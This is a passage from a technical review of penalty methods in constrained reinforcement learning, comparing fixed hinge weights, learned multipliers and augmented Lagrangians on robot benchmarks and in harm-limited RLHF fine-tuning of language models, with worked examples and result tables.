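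CSPO instead adjusts the strength of the penalty to the slope of the cost. Besides its multiplier, it adds a squared hinge with a weight proportional to $1/\lVert\nabla J_c\rVert^2$, derived from the shortest step that would return the policy to the limit if the cost were linear. The correction is therefore stronger where the cost is less sensitive to the network's weights. When the policy is saturated, the linear calculation can greatly overestimate the step needed. At $\theta = 8$ in the running example, it gives about 2,100, when about 9 would be enough. Belouadah and colleagues clip and smooth the weight, and they list noisy estimates of the cost gradient as a limitation.

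### Augmented Lagrangian methods

The augmented Lagrangian removes the need for a weight above $\lambda^*$ by learning the multiplier and using a quadratic penalty only to stabilize it. Dai, Ji and colleagues, in *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply this to neural policies in an algorithm called APPO. If $x$ is the excess cost, $\lambda$ the current multiplier and $\sigma$ the weight of the quadratic term, the weight on the cost gradient is $\max(0, \lambda + \sigma x)$. Training settles where this equals $\lambda^*$, so

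$$x = \frac{\lambda^* - \lambda}{\sigma}.$$

The algorithm then sets $\lambda$ to $\max(0, \lambda + \sigma x)$. In the running example with $\sigma = 10$ and $\lambda = 0$, the policy settles at $p = 0.4$. The update raises $\lambda$ to 1, and the policy settles at exactly 0.3. One correction is enough because the policy fully settles between updates. APPO updates the multiplier alongside the policy, so in practice the multiplier approaches $\lambda^*$ more gradually.

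Dai and colleagues prove that the method has the same solutions as the constrained problem for every $\sigma$ above some finite value. Over all policies, any positive $\sigma$ works, because $v$ is concave. Without concavity, $\sigma$ must exceed a positive threshold. In the cosine problem, with the multiplier at its correct value of 0.577, the wrong endpoint scores $0.125\sigma + 0.289$ and the true solution scores 0.866, so $\sigma$ must exceed 4.6. The augmented Lagrangian can therefore recover the true solution despite a duality gap that makes an ordinary multiplier fail, though training can still get stuck at the endpoint, where the cost has no slope.

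To avoid tuning $\sigma$, APPO multiplies it by a constant whenever its measure of the violation exceeds $1/\sigma$. Sampling noise can trigger this rule even when the policy is exactly right. If the running example has reached $p = 0.3$ and $\lambda = 1$, with 100 episodes per batch, the estimated excess has a standard deviation of 0.046.

| σ | Violation that triggers an increase | Chance per batch at the correct policy |
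|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.5% |
| 20 | 0.05 | 14% |
| 40 | 0.025 | 29% |
| 80 | 0.0125 | 39% |

If each increase doubles $\sigma$, the first takes about 70 batches on average and the next three take about 13 altogether. Because the rule never lowers $\sigma$, noise alone can keep raising it. The multiplier also becomes erratic, because each update multiplies the sampling error by $\sigma$. At $\sigma = 80$, a typical batch moves the multiplier by 3.7, although its correct value is 1. A growth factor close to 1 would slow the growth of $\sigma$, and a cap would stop it. Dai and colleagues report stable results over a wide range of settings, but the rule as published has no cap.

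Noise can also cause the opposite error in such a rule. When costs are rare and severe, many batches contain no costly episode, so a schedule that raises the weight only after a measured violation will often leave it unchanged when the policy is over the limit.

### When the problem changes after training

If a designer freezes the policy before deployment, the penalty weight has no further effect, and the policy's expected cost changes with the environment. In the earlier example with two equally likely contexts, the best policy takes the risk 60% of the time in A and never in B. If A later makes up 80% of episodes, the same policy has an expected cost of 0.48. No choice of $\kappa$ during training would have prevented this, because every weight above the threshold leads to the same policy.

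If learning continues, a change in the environment can push $\lambda^*$ above the weight. In the running example with $\kappa = 1.25$ and exact costs, the best policy is still $p = 0.3$ if the risky action's reward rises from 1 to 1.2. If it rises to 1.5, each additional unit of risk adds 1.5 in reward but only 1.25 in penalty, so training moves $p$ to 1. The table compares a frozen policy with two that keep learning.

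| Change | New λ* | True cost, frozen policy | True cost, learning with κ = 1.25 | True cost, learning with κ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Risky reward rises to 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Cost detector misses half the violations | 2 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Risky action's true cost doubles | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The faulty detector halves the measured cost of each risky action, so a unit of measured cost now brings 2 units of reward, and a weight of 1.25 is too small. A larger weight holds the measured cost at 0.3, but the true cost is then 0.6. Raising the weight further or learning the multiplier cannot fix this, because both act on the measured cost.

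A designer can detect a drift in $\lambda^*$ by tracking how often the penalty is active. Near the limit, it is active on a share $\lambda^*/\kappa$ of updates. With $\kappa = 1.25$, this share rises from 80% to 96% as the risky reward rises from 1 to 1.2, even though the expected cost barely moves when the algorithm measures it exactly. With batches of 100 episodes, the policy also drifts upward, from 0.34 to 0.385, before it breaks away. A designer could raise the weight whenever the penalty is active on more than half of the updates and lower it when the penalty is active on fewer. This rule would steer $\kappa$ toward $2\lambda^*$, the one weight at which sampling noise does not move the policy off the limit. The rule relies on the small-step analysis of the running example, so it would need testing on a neural policy.

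A learned multiplier adjusts to such changes without a separate rule. In the augmented Lagrangian with $\sigma = 10$, raising the risky reward to 1.5 moves the policy to 0.35, and one multiplier update brings it back to 0.3. A policy that takes the multiplier as an input can adjust without further training of the network.

The cost limit may also change. Since $v$ is concave over all policies, tightening the limit never lowers $\lambda^*$, so a weight chosen under a loose limit may be too small under a strict one. Dai and colleagues tuned several algorithms on a navigation task with a limit of 50, then also ran them at 25 with the same settings. They concluded that P3O and a log-barrier method may need further tuning for different limits, while APPO adapted. This fits the theory, but they did not measure the multipliers, so a larger $\lambda^*$ may not be the cause.

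### Planning for the worst case

A designer who expects the environment to change can train for the worst case within a set of possible environments. In a robust CMDP, the policy maximizes its lowest expected reward across the transition probabilities in the set and must keep expected cost within the limit under all of them. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) shows that such a problem can have a positive duality gap even when all stationary policies are allowed.

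In its example, the agent earns a reward of 1 for each step in a home state, and it must also collect enough of a second reward by visiting another state. Each attempt to move there succeeds with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75, and the agent always returns home from there. The discount factor is 0.5, and a stationary policy only has to choose how often to try. The worst case for the main reward is a success probability of 0.75, because the agent is away from home more often, while the worst case for the requirement is 0.25, so the agent must plan for both.

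The paper reports a gap of 21/22 when the required amount of the second reward is 1. This is not a real gap, because no policy can meet that requirement. Even an agent that always tries to move can guarantee only 2/9. With a smaller requirement of 0.1, the paper's formulas still give a gap of 0.027, between a best reward of 1.727 and a dual value of 1.755.

The gap arises because the best reward under a requirement $z$ is

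$$2 - \frac{3z}{1+z},$$

which is convex in $z$. Tossing a coin at the start of each episode to choose between always trying to move and never trying would achieve the dual value. In an ordinary CMDP, a single stationary policy could match the coin toss. Here, the policy that matches it at a success probability of 0.75 does not match it at 0.25.

The hinge penalty is still exact with a large enough weight, but the dual multiplier can be too small to use as that weight. At a requirement of 0.1, the dual multiplier is 2.45, and the weight must exceed 2.73 for the penalty to be exact. With a weight of 2.6, an agent that never tries to move scores $2 - 0.26 = 1.74$, while the correct policy scores 1.727. A designer who solved the dual problem and added a small margin would therefore train a policy that ignores the requirement.

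The paper's method, Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO), uses neither a multiplier nor a penalty weight. It keeps a record of the best worst-case reward achieved so far by a policy that meets the constraints, and at each iteration it does one of three things:

- If the policy violates a constraint by more than a tolerance, it takes a step that improves only that constraint.
- If the constraints hold but the reward has fallen below the record by more than the tolerance, it takes a step that improves only the reward.
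- If both are satisfactory, it saves the policy and updates the record.

When the policy is over the limit, the update doesn't use the reward, so no increase in reward can outweigh the constraint. This removes the failure at $\kappa = 1.25$ in the running example but doesn't help with a faulty cost detector.

The guarantee covers a table of action probabilities, not a neural network. After $T$ iterations, the loss in reward and the violation are each at most of order $1/\sqrt T$ plus a term proportional to $c$, the largest distance between two sets of transition probabilities that the designer considers possible. More training does not remove the second term, so a designer who allows for a wider range of environments gets a weaker guarantee. The first version of the paper used an inequality that fails when an advantage is negative, and so left this term out. A public review discussion uncovered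 the mistake.

In a test on a small grid with a cost limit of 0.2, agents trained in an environment where every move succeeded, then were tested in one where they could slip. RRPO learned a longer path that stayed safe when the agent slipped. CRPO, the earlier algorithm that RRPO extends, learned the shortest path, where slipping could exceed the limit. Neither algorithm has a penalty weight, so CRPO failed because its policy stayed fixed when the environment changed, not because $\lambda^*$ rose above a penalty weight.

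## What benchmarks show about fixed penalty weights

On common benchmarks, a hinge penalty with one fixed weight has kept average cost close to the limit, while a fixed weighted sum has usually missed the limit unless someone searched for the right weight. The evidence for the hinge is limited because most published results for P3O, the main hinge algorithm, use a weight of 20, and few papers report results for any other weight.

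### The tests and the baselines

Many papers use variants of two tasks from the 2017 paper on constrained policy optimization (CPO). In Circle, the agent earns reward for moving quickly around a circle of radius 10 and incurs a cost of 1 for each step on which its horizontal position is beyond 3. Zhang and colleagues set the limit at 50 per 1,000-step episode, so the agent can be outside the safe zone for at most 5% of its steps. In Gather, the agent has 100 steps to collect apples, worth 1 each, among an equal number of bombs. Collecting a bomb gives a reward of −1 and a cost of 1, and the limit is 0.5 bombs per episode. The agent is either a simple point mass or a four-legged "ant", so the tasks have names such as AntCircle and PointGather.

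OpenAI released Safety Gym in 2019. Its navigation tasks, such as PointGoal, assign a cost for entering hazards. Safety Gym's successor, Safety Gymnasium (2023), also has running tasks that reward forward progress and assign a cost for excessive speed. The usual cost limit in both is 25 per episode.

These limits apply to the total cost of an episode, but the theorems about P3O concern discounted cost. In a 1,000-step episode, a policy that incurs a cost of 0.05 per step has a total cost of 50 but, with a discount factor of 0.99, a discounted cost of about 5. Ranking policies by either measure gives the same order if cost accrues steadily, but the order can differ if some policies incur their costs late in the episode.

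A fixed-weight baseline keeps its penalty weight constant throughout training. With a reward penalty, this means running an ordinary algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) on $r - \kappa c$. Papers often group this with the hinge as "penalty methods". Belouadah and colleagues describe such methods as adding a cost penalty to the reward objective, and cite P3O as an example. They conclude that penalty methods often need large or problem-dependent weights, but their main argument concerns smooth penalties and does not apply to P3O's hinge.

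In PointGather, each bomb the agent hits already lowers the reward by 1, so running PPO without a constraint tests a reward penalty of weight 1. Zhang and colleagues report that this penalty deters the agent to some extent, but that the agent still hits too many bombs to meet the limit. A larger weight, which this run did not test, might have brought the average number of bombs hit below the limit of 0.5.

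### Searching for the weight in a weighted sum

The clearest measurements of how hard it is to tune a weighted sum come from supervised learning. Ramirez and colleagues argue that a fixed weighted sum is the wrong default when a requirement must be met, though they accept it for soft preferences.

In one experiment, researchers trained a neural network under the requirement that at least half of its parameters be zero. They started with two penalty coefficients, one that left 25% of the parameters nonzero and one that left 85%, and repeatedly tried a value in between. It took seven full training runs to get within one percentage point of the target. In their timing tests, learning a multiplier added less than 2% to the time of a single training run on a sparsity task.

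In another experiment, a classifier had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. None of 20 fixed penalty coefficients spanning six orders of magnitude hit that target. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. With the coefficient that came closest to the target while meeting the requirement, the classifier had an accuracy of 74%, compared with 84% with a learned multiplier. The learned multiplier hit the target for 15 of 20 step sizes from the same grid.

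Ramirez and colleagues note that a finer search might find a suitable coefficient between 1, the largest that was too small, and 2.15, the smallest that was too large. If the duality gap is zero in this problem, the multiplier $\lambda^*$ lies in that interval. A hinge penalty would then be exact for the six largest of the 20 coefficients, because they exceed $\lambda^*$, whereas none of the 20 was suitable for the weighted sum. Ramirez and colleagues did not run this comparison, and they exclude penalties on the violation from their critique.

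A suitable weight is also easier to find with a hinge. If the trained model breaks the limit, the designer raises the weight and retrains. With a weighted sum, the designer can also set the coefficient too high, which gives a model that meets the limit but performs worse than it should. The hinge has a milder form of this problem, because a very large weight slows training and makes the policy more cautious when costs are noisy.

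### P3O's clipped loss

P3O combines the hinge with PPO's method of keeping updates small. Let $w$ be the probability of a recorded action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and let $\text{clip}(w)$ be $w$ restricted to the range from 0.8 to 1.2. P3O minimizes

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\min(wA_r,\ \text{clip}(w)A_r)\big] + \kappa\max\Big(0,\ \mathbb{E}\big[\max(wA_c,\ \text{clip}(w)A_c)\big] + (1-\gamma)(J_c - d)\Big),$$

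where $A_r$ and $A_c$ are the action's reward and cost advantages under the old policy. The first term is PPO's standard loss. It stops rewarding an update once a good action has become 20% more likely or a bad one 20% less likely. The cost term works the same way, so the penalty stops falling once a costly action has become 20% less likely.

Clipping changes how large a weight each update needs. Suppose the policy in the running example has $p = 0.4$, the limit is 0.3, and the algorithm knows the costs exactly. At first, the penalty pushes $p$ down with a force of $\kappa$, and the reward pushes it up with a force of 1. Below $p = 0.32$, the risky action has become more than 20% less likely, so only the growing probability of the safe action still lowers the penalty, and the downward force drops to $0.4\kappa$. With $\kappa = 2$, this is weaker than the reward's force, so the update stops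 at 0.32. With $\kappa = 20$, the update continues to 0.28, where the safe action has become 20% more likely and the penalty stops changing. In both cases, the next update brings $p$ to exactly 0.3.

For this single update, clipping raises the weight needed to get below 0.32 from 1 to 2.5. Clipping doesn't affect the final policy, because its limits move with the policy, but it helps explain why a weight well above the multiplier speeds up recovery from a violation.

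### P3O's results

Zhang and colleagues compared P3O with CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS on AntCircle and PointGather. PPO-Lagrangian learns a multiplier, while FOCOPS finds the best update over all policies and then fits the network to it. They trained each algorithm for 10 million steps with five random seeds and set $\kappa = 20$ for P3O. The table gives means with 95% confidence intervals.

| Algorithm | AntCircle reward | AntCircle cost (limit 50) | PointGather reward | PointGather cost (limit 0.5) |
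|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 253.9 ± 11.7 | 46.2 ± 7.5 | 4.57 ± 0.54 | 0.51 ± 0.10 |
| CPO | 214.5 ± 26.3 | 57.7 ± 9.4 | 3.11 ± 0.29 | 0.73 ± 0.17 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 189.8 ± 52.1 | 27.7 ± 7.3 | 3.49 ± 0.33 | 0.48 ± 0.09 |
| FOCOPS | 232.1 ± 19.9 | 34.5 ± 11.2 | 3.14 ± 0.79 | 0.51 ± 0.14 |

P3O had the highest reward on both tasks. On PointGather it earned 31% more than the next-best algorithm, with a similar cost. On AntCircle it earned 9% more than FOCOPS, but that difference of about 22 points is slightly smaller than the uncertainty in the comparison. The confidence intervals are also too narrow, because they rely on a normal approximation with only five seeds. The usual small-sample correction would widen them by about 40%.

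In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, P3O's average cost was near the limit, which is not enough to support their claim that it satisfies the constraint. On PointGather the mean was slightly above 0.5, and on AntCircle the interval ran from 38.7 to 53.7.

Some of P3O's advantage on AntCircle may come from using more of the allowed cost. P3O used 92% of it, compared with only 55% for PPO-Lagrangian. Zhang and colleagues started PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier at 1. Belouadah and colleagues, who started it at 0.001, also tested other starting values and found that large ones often made PPO-Lagrangian overly conservative. A different starting value might therefore have narrowed the gap.

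The PointGather result can be compared with the earlier analysis of sampling noise. Each batch had 30 episodes. If bomb hits vary like a Poisson count and the multiplier is a tenth of $\kappa$, the small-step formula predicts a final cost of about 0.36, well below the measured 0.51. However, P3O takes several gradient steps on each batch, and large updates remove most of the bias from sampling noise. The measured cost fits the large-update case better, although the multiplier for this task is unknown.

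### One weight for several tasks

Zhang and colleagues say that normalizing the advantages lets a fixed $\kappa$ work well across tasks. They used $\kappa = 20$ in all their experiments, with cost limits from 0.5 to 50.

The P3O experiments included a navigation task with separate limits on entering hazards and hitting pillars. When the loss contained a hinge for only one of these costs, P3O controlled that cost and exceeded the limit on the other. With both hinges, it met both limits at the end of training but earned a lower return. In another experiment, three agents had to reach separate targets without colliding, and the hinge reportedly kept collisions within the limit of 0.5.

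The theory makes it plausible that one weight could work for all these tasks. A weight of 20 is enough for every task whose normalized threshold is below 20, so it doesn't need to be close to any of those thresholds.

However, normalizing the advantages also changes the size of each correction. The loss adds the predicted change in cost to the current excess, $J_c - d$. If the algorithm divides the cost advantages by their standard deviation $\sigma_c$ but does not rescale the excess, the penalty switches off once the update has removed $\sigma_c$ times the excess. In the running example at $p = 0.4$, $\sigma_c$ is 0.49, so each update removes about half the excess. Making each risky action cost 10 instead of 1 and setting the limit to 3 would change only the units of the problem. But $\sigma_c$ would then be 4.9, and the penalty would stay on until the update had removed almost five times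 the excess, though clipping would stop the update before then. The fixed weight therefore does not make P3O independent of the units of cost.

Later papers have tested the claim only in part. Belouadah and colleagues ran P3O with $\kappa = 20$ on Safety Gymnasium as a baseline for their own algorithm, CSPO. They used five running tasks and four navigation tasks, with five seeds per task and a cost limit of 25. They did not vary P3O's weight, so the results can show whether 20 works on a new task but not whether another weight would work better. The table gives the results on Hopper, a one-legged running task, averaged over the last 100 rounds of training without the highest and lowest quarters.

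| Algorithm | How it handles cost | Return | Cost (limit 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSPO | Learned multiplier and squared hinge | 1,692 ± 70 | 7.1 |
| CPO | Constrained update | 1,639 ± 102 | 28.1 |
| EPO | Softplus penalty, rising weight | 1,340 ± 132 | 12.1 |
| P3O | Hinge, weight 20 | 1,255 ± 246 | 24.4 |
| APPO | Augmented Lagrangian | 1,230 ± 306 | 23.6 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Learned multiplier | 607 ± 475 | 22.6 |
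| IPO | Log barrier, weight 10 | 186 ± 9 | 27.1 |

P3O's average cost was just within the limit, so a weight of $\kappa = 20$ was large enough on this task, and the policy was not too cautious. But CSPO earned about a third more reward at less than a third of the cost, with a network of the same size, so P3O's policy is not the constrained optimum. Training looks more likely to have stopped at the wrong solution than the penalty to have been too strong or too weak, since neither error would make the policy worse on both reward and cost. A sweep of $\kappa$ on Hopper would be needed to rule out the weight as a cause.

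Other studies give some reason to doubt that one weight is enough. Dai and colleagues found that P3O may need retuning when the cost limit changes. Zhang and colleagues found that P3O worked for several limits on AntCircle and was stable over a wide range of $\kappa$, but they give final numbers only for a weight of 20. Gao and colleagues' objection that a linear penalty recovers too slowly from severe violations is also unanswered, because final cost doesn't measure how quickly a policy recovers.

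With a single weight, the log-barrier method IPO did worse, and its average cost exceeded the limit on eight of the nine tasks. It reached 34.7 on a navigation task in which a robot car has to press buttons. A log barrier is undefined above the limit, so IPO's behavior there depends on the software, and its failures are not evidence against P3O's hinge penalty.

### What an oversized weight costs

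*Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* reports the most informative sweep of a penalty weight. The sweep uses a quadratic penalty in grid-world experiments where the agent maximizes entropy under a safety limit. The table shows roughly how many rounds of training the policy gradient penalty method needed to converge at each weight.

| Penalty weight | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
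|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs to convergence | 2,200 | 2,800 | 3,500 | 5,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 |

Multiplying the weight by 20,000 made training only 4.5 times longer, whereas the theoretical bound on the number of iterations grows about a hundredfold over the same range because it is proportional to one plus the weight. The final entropy barely changed once the weight was large enough to meet the limit. The violation kept shrinking as the weight grew, which theory predicts for a quadratic penalty.

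Training converges faster with the smallest weights partly because the problem is easier, with a solution close to the unconstrained one. The useful comparison is between weights large enough to enforce the limit, where a tenfold increase required 40% to 43% more training.

On the harder cart-and-pole task described earlier, changing the penalty weight made no detectable difference to the final entropy. The average was between 787 and 826 for weights of 10, 50, 100 and 200, with standard deviations above 200. But this may be a weak test of sensitivity to the weight, because at a weight of 200 the final policies were on average 13.7 units below the limit, where the penalty is zero.

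None of these results transfers directly to a hinge penalty, because a hinge weight that is too large causes wider swings or a more cautious policy. Entropy is also an easier objective than an ordinary reward because it is strictly concave in the occupancy measure, so only one occupancy measure maximizes it.

### Fixed weights against learned multipliers

The same paper compares its method with the tuned primal-dual algorithm in the grid world. The researchers checked the policy from each of the last 1,000 epochs, with ten seeds.

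| Method | Violation at most 0.1 | Violation at most 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed quadratic penalty | 97.2% | 92.4% |
| Primal-dual | 65.3% | 51.0% |

About half of the primal-dual policies met the tighter tolerance, as expected for policies that oscillated around the limit. The percentages cover 10,000 saved policies, but successive policies from one run are nearly the same, so the evidence is closer to ten independent samples per method.

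Learned multipliers did better in the Safety Gymnasium tests. With one initial value and one learning rate for all nine tasks, PPO-Lagrangian kept average cost within the limit on five tasks and exceeded it by at most 5.5 on the other four. Its reward was less reliable, with a return of only 607 on Hopper. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that damping, the usual remedy for an oscillating multiplier, adds its own settings.

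Belouadah and colleagues designed CSPO's slope-based correction to reduce this oscillation. They measured how many rounds of training each algorithm needed to return to the limit after a violation. CSPO recovered fastest on six of the nine tasks, taking 3.1 rounds on PointGoal, for example, compared with 7.1 for PPO-Lagrangian. APPO was faster on the other three. The published recovery figures cover only CSPO and five algorithms that learn a multiplier or a similar dual variable, so they don't show how quickly a hinge recovers.

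CSPO's correction also has a setting, the fraction of the violation that each update tries to remove. Belouadah and colleagues used 0.85 for running tasks and 0.3 for navigation, so CSPO needed different values for the two groups of tasks even though it adapts to the slope of the cost. They also tried raising the fraction as the violation grows, which controlled cost about as well as the fixed values but did not consistently earn more reward.

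The paper describes CSPO as consistently achieving the best returns on the running tasks, but the reported results on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, contradict this. CSPO's return there was 2,008, while four other algorithms met the cost limit and had higher returns.

| Algorithm | Return on HalfCheetah | Cost (limit 25) |
|---|---|---|
| FOCOPS | 2,871 ± 74 | 20.3 |
| PPO with a damped multiplier | 2,798 ± 380 | 24.2 |
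| C-TRPO | 2,749 ± 314 | 15.3 |
| EPO | 2,102 ± 118 | 10.9 |
| CSPO | 2,008 ± 416 | 15.5 |

On the running tasks, the return of C-TRPO, an algorithm by Milosevic and colleagues that restricts each update to safe policies, was 37% higher than that of CSPO at almost the same cost. PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 1,841. Its damped version, which uses the kind of control that Ramirez and colleagues recommend, had a return about 50% higher at a similar cost. On the four navigation tasks, however, the damped version did poorly. Its returns were about 6 on PointGoal and CarGoal, compared with 22 and 28 for the undamped version. A weight or multiplier rule that works well on running tasks can therefore fail on navigation, so results from one kind of task are a poor guide to the other.

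## Harm limits and penalty weights in language model fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a language model under a harm limit involves the same choice between penalties as safe robot control. In one set of tests on 7-billion-parameter models, a fixed hinge weight gave safer responses than a learned multiplier, but replacing the model that scores harm improved safety slightly more than changing the penalty did. The theorem behind the fixed weight also does not prove that the penalty is exact.

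Published tests of these methods date from 2023 to 2025 and use models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. A limited literature search, which did not target the newest models, found no 2026 test of a hinge or per-response penalty on a current frontier model.

### A prompt and a response as a one-step problem

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's responses, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and the language model trains on that network's scores. With a harm limit there are two such networks. A reward model scores how helpful response $y$ is to prompt $x$, and a cost model scores how harmful it is. If the prompt is the state and the whole response is a single action, the problem has one step:

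$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le d.$$

The KL term keeps the policy close to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model before this stage of training. Training still works token by token. The reward and cost arrive with the last token, and the KL term applies to every token.

For a fixed weight $\lambda$ on cost, the best policy has an explicit form:

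$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda c(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

This policy is unique because the KL term makes the objective strictly concave in the response probabilities. It is also stochastic, since every response the reference model can produce has a positive probability.

Suppose a user asks for something harmful, and the model either complies, with reward 1 and cost 1, or refuses, with reward 0 and cost 0. The limit on average cost is 0.3 and $\beta = 0.1$. If the reference model complies half the time, the multiplier $\lambda^*$ that gives a compliance rate of 0.3 is 1.085, as in the earlier example with an entropy bonus. If the reference model complies 10% of the time, $\lambda^*$ is 0.865. The multiplier therefore depends on the reference model as well as on the reward and cost.

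As with the entropy bonus, a fixed weight $\lambda$ must be accurate, because the average cost falls at a rate of $\text{Var}(c)/\beta$ as $\lambda$ rises, where the variance is over the policy's responses to a prompt. A hinge penalty does not need an accurate weight. The convex theorem applies to it directly when the policy can be any distribution over responses, because the average cost is linear in the response probabilities.

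The explicit form also makes $\lambda^*$ easier to find. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) shows that this problem has no duality gap and that the dual is a convex function of $\lambda$ alone. A designer can therefore solve for the multiplier first and fine-tune once with that weight. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the same single-variable reduction when the model generates responses.

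These results concern all distributions over responses, but a network can represent only some of them. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) argues that a neural policy may be unable to reach the exact optimum, and instead updates the policy and the multiplier together, with a correction that damps their oscillation. Zhang et al. report that iterative primal-dual methods often fail to converge on language models, and that one-shot methods do not reach the network's best weights. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) does not require knowing the multiplier in advance and trains two models instead of the three that earlier methods needed. All of these methods use a multiplier, which may be too small to serve as a hinge weight for a network.

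### Safe RLHF and its learned multiplier

The usual starting point is an algorithm that Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) tested in *Safe RLHF* on Alpaca-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. Crowdworkers labelled a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, so they did not have to weigh one against the other.

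The cost model learns from both the rankings and the labels. The labels set the sign of its scores, positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones. Dai and colleagues originally wanted every response to every prompt to have a cost of at most zero. Because this is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, they limited the average cost instead.

Safe RLHF uses the primal-dual training described earlier, but it also divides each policy update by $1 + \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the multiplier on the cost. With $\lambda = 9$, the reward has a weight of 0.1 and the cost a weight of 0.9, so a large multiplier does not produce a large step.

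Human evaluators rated the model as more helpful and less harmful than the original after three rounds of training, with new adversarial prompts added from the second round on. Dai and colleagues also report that their method balanced the two goals better than reward shaping with a static weight. That baseline is a fixed weighted sum, so the comparison is not evidence against a fixed hinge weight.

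### Certifiable Safe RLHF and its theorem

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, October 2025) replaces the learned multiplier with a hinge penalty with a fixed weight $\kappa$. The method, CS-RLHF, subtracts $\kappa\max(0, J_c - d)$ from the expected reward, where $J_c$ is the expected cost and $d$ is its limit, and adds the usual KL term in training. It also replaces the cost model with a classifier that estimates the probability that a response is unsafe, so costs lie between 0 and 1.

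Their theorem assumes that rewards are at most $R_{\max}$ in absolute value. If $\kappa \ge R_{\max}/\epsilon$, the best policy under the hinge penalty exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$ and earns at least as much reward as the constrained optimum. The constrained optimum incurs no penalty, and the proof assumes its reward is at least zero, so its score is also at least zero. A policy that exceeds the limit by more than $\epsilon$ scores less than $R_{\max} - \kappa\epsilon \le 0$, so it cannot be the best.

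This argument does not require convexity, Slater's condition or a zero duality gap, so it holds for the best setting of a network's parameters. But unlike an exact penalty guarantee, it allows a violation of up to $\epsilon$, and the required penalty weight grows without bound as $\epsilon$ shrinks. In the compliance and refusal example without the KL term, the exactness threshold is 1, but the theorem requires a weight of 100 to guarantee an excess of at most 0.01.

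The claim that the penalized policy earns at least as much reward as the constrained optimum adds little. It holds for every penalty weight, including zero, because removing the limit never lowers the highest reward a policy can earn. When the penalized policy earns strictly more than the constrained optimum, it does so by exceeding the limit.

The assumption that the constrained optimum has a nonnegative reward can also fail. Suppose refusing has reward $-1$ and complying has reward 1 and cost 1, with a limit of 0. For $\epsilon = 0.6$ the theorem requires a weight of 1.67. The penalized reward is then $-0.67$ for always complying and $-1$ for always refusing, so the policy that maximizes it always complies and exceeds the limit by 1. Doubling the required weight to $2R_{\max}/\epsilon$ repairs the proof. This matters because a reward model trained on comparisons learns only differences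 between rewards, so the sign of a reward is arbitrary. The KL term, which the theorem omits, can also make the optimum's value negative.

### The weight that CS-RLHF uses

Pandit and colleagues train with $\kappa = 20$, which they chose after trying several values to balance helpfulness and safety. They acknowledge that their bound calls for ever larger weights as $\epsilon$ shrinks, and say their algorithm does not use $R_{\max}$. Their training settings include a clipping range of 50 for scores. If 50 is the bound on the reward, a weight of 20 guarantees only that the average cost exceeds the limit by at most 2.5. This guarantee is uninformative for the model they trained because the cost can never exceed 1. Guaranteeing an excess of at most 0.1 would take a weight of 500.

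The paper's settings list the limit $d$ as $-0.4$ and $-0.5$, which no policy can meet when costs are at least 0. If these values were literal, the penalty would always apply and the method would be a fixed weighted sum. More likely, the settings follow the sign convention of Safe RLHF, in which the limit is $-d$. The limit would then be 0.4 or 0.5, close to the paper's cut-off of 0.5 for a single unsafe response.

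A limit of 0.4 on the average probability of harm is loose, yet human evaluators found only 8.5% of the trained model's responses unsafe on JailbreakBench, a set of 200 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. A hinge penalty with exact costs is zero once the average is under the limit, so it cannot by itself explain such a low rate.

Randomness from small batches may explain why the model trained by Pandit and colleagues ended up safer than the limit requires. The algorithm turns the penalty on or off based on the average cost of a minibatch, and under the published settings each device processes four responses at a time. If the average covers only those four, one clearly unsafe response leaves the penalty off and two turn it on. In the running example with a limit of 0.4 and a weight of 20, the binomial calculation used earlier for sampled costs gives a settling point near 0.10. The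 enforcement that Pandit and colleagues call deterministic therefore depends on which responses happen to share a batch.

Pandit and colleagues tested two settings of the penalty weight. When the weight varied between 3 and 10, nearly half of the previously unsafe responses to jailbreak prompts became safe. With a fixed weight of 30, every response was in the safe region, but many had low reward scores. If both weights are above the exactness threshold, the loss of helpfulness at 30 must come from the training effects described earlier. The comparison can't locate the threshold, because it changed both the size of the weight and whether it was fixed. They list as a limitation that the weight depends on the task.

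### Separating the penalty from the cost model

CS-RLHF changes both the penalty and the cost model, so a comparison with Safe RLHF cannot show which change helped. Pandit and colleagues therefore trained a policy for each combination and tested all four on JailbreakBench. Human evaluators and WildGuard, an external safety classifier, judged the responses.

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe, human | Safe and helpful, human | Safe, WildGuard |
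|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Learned multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed hinge | 67.5% | 62.5% | 63.5% |
| CS-RLHF | Learned multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
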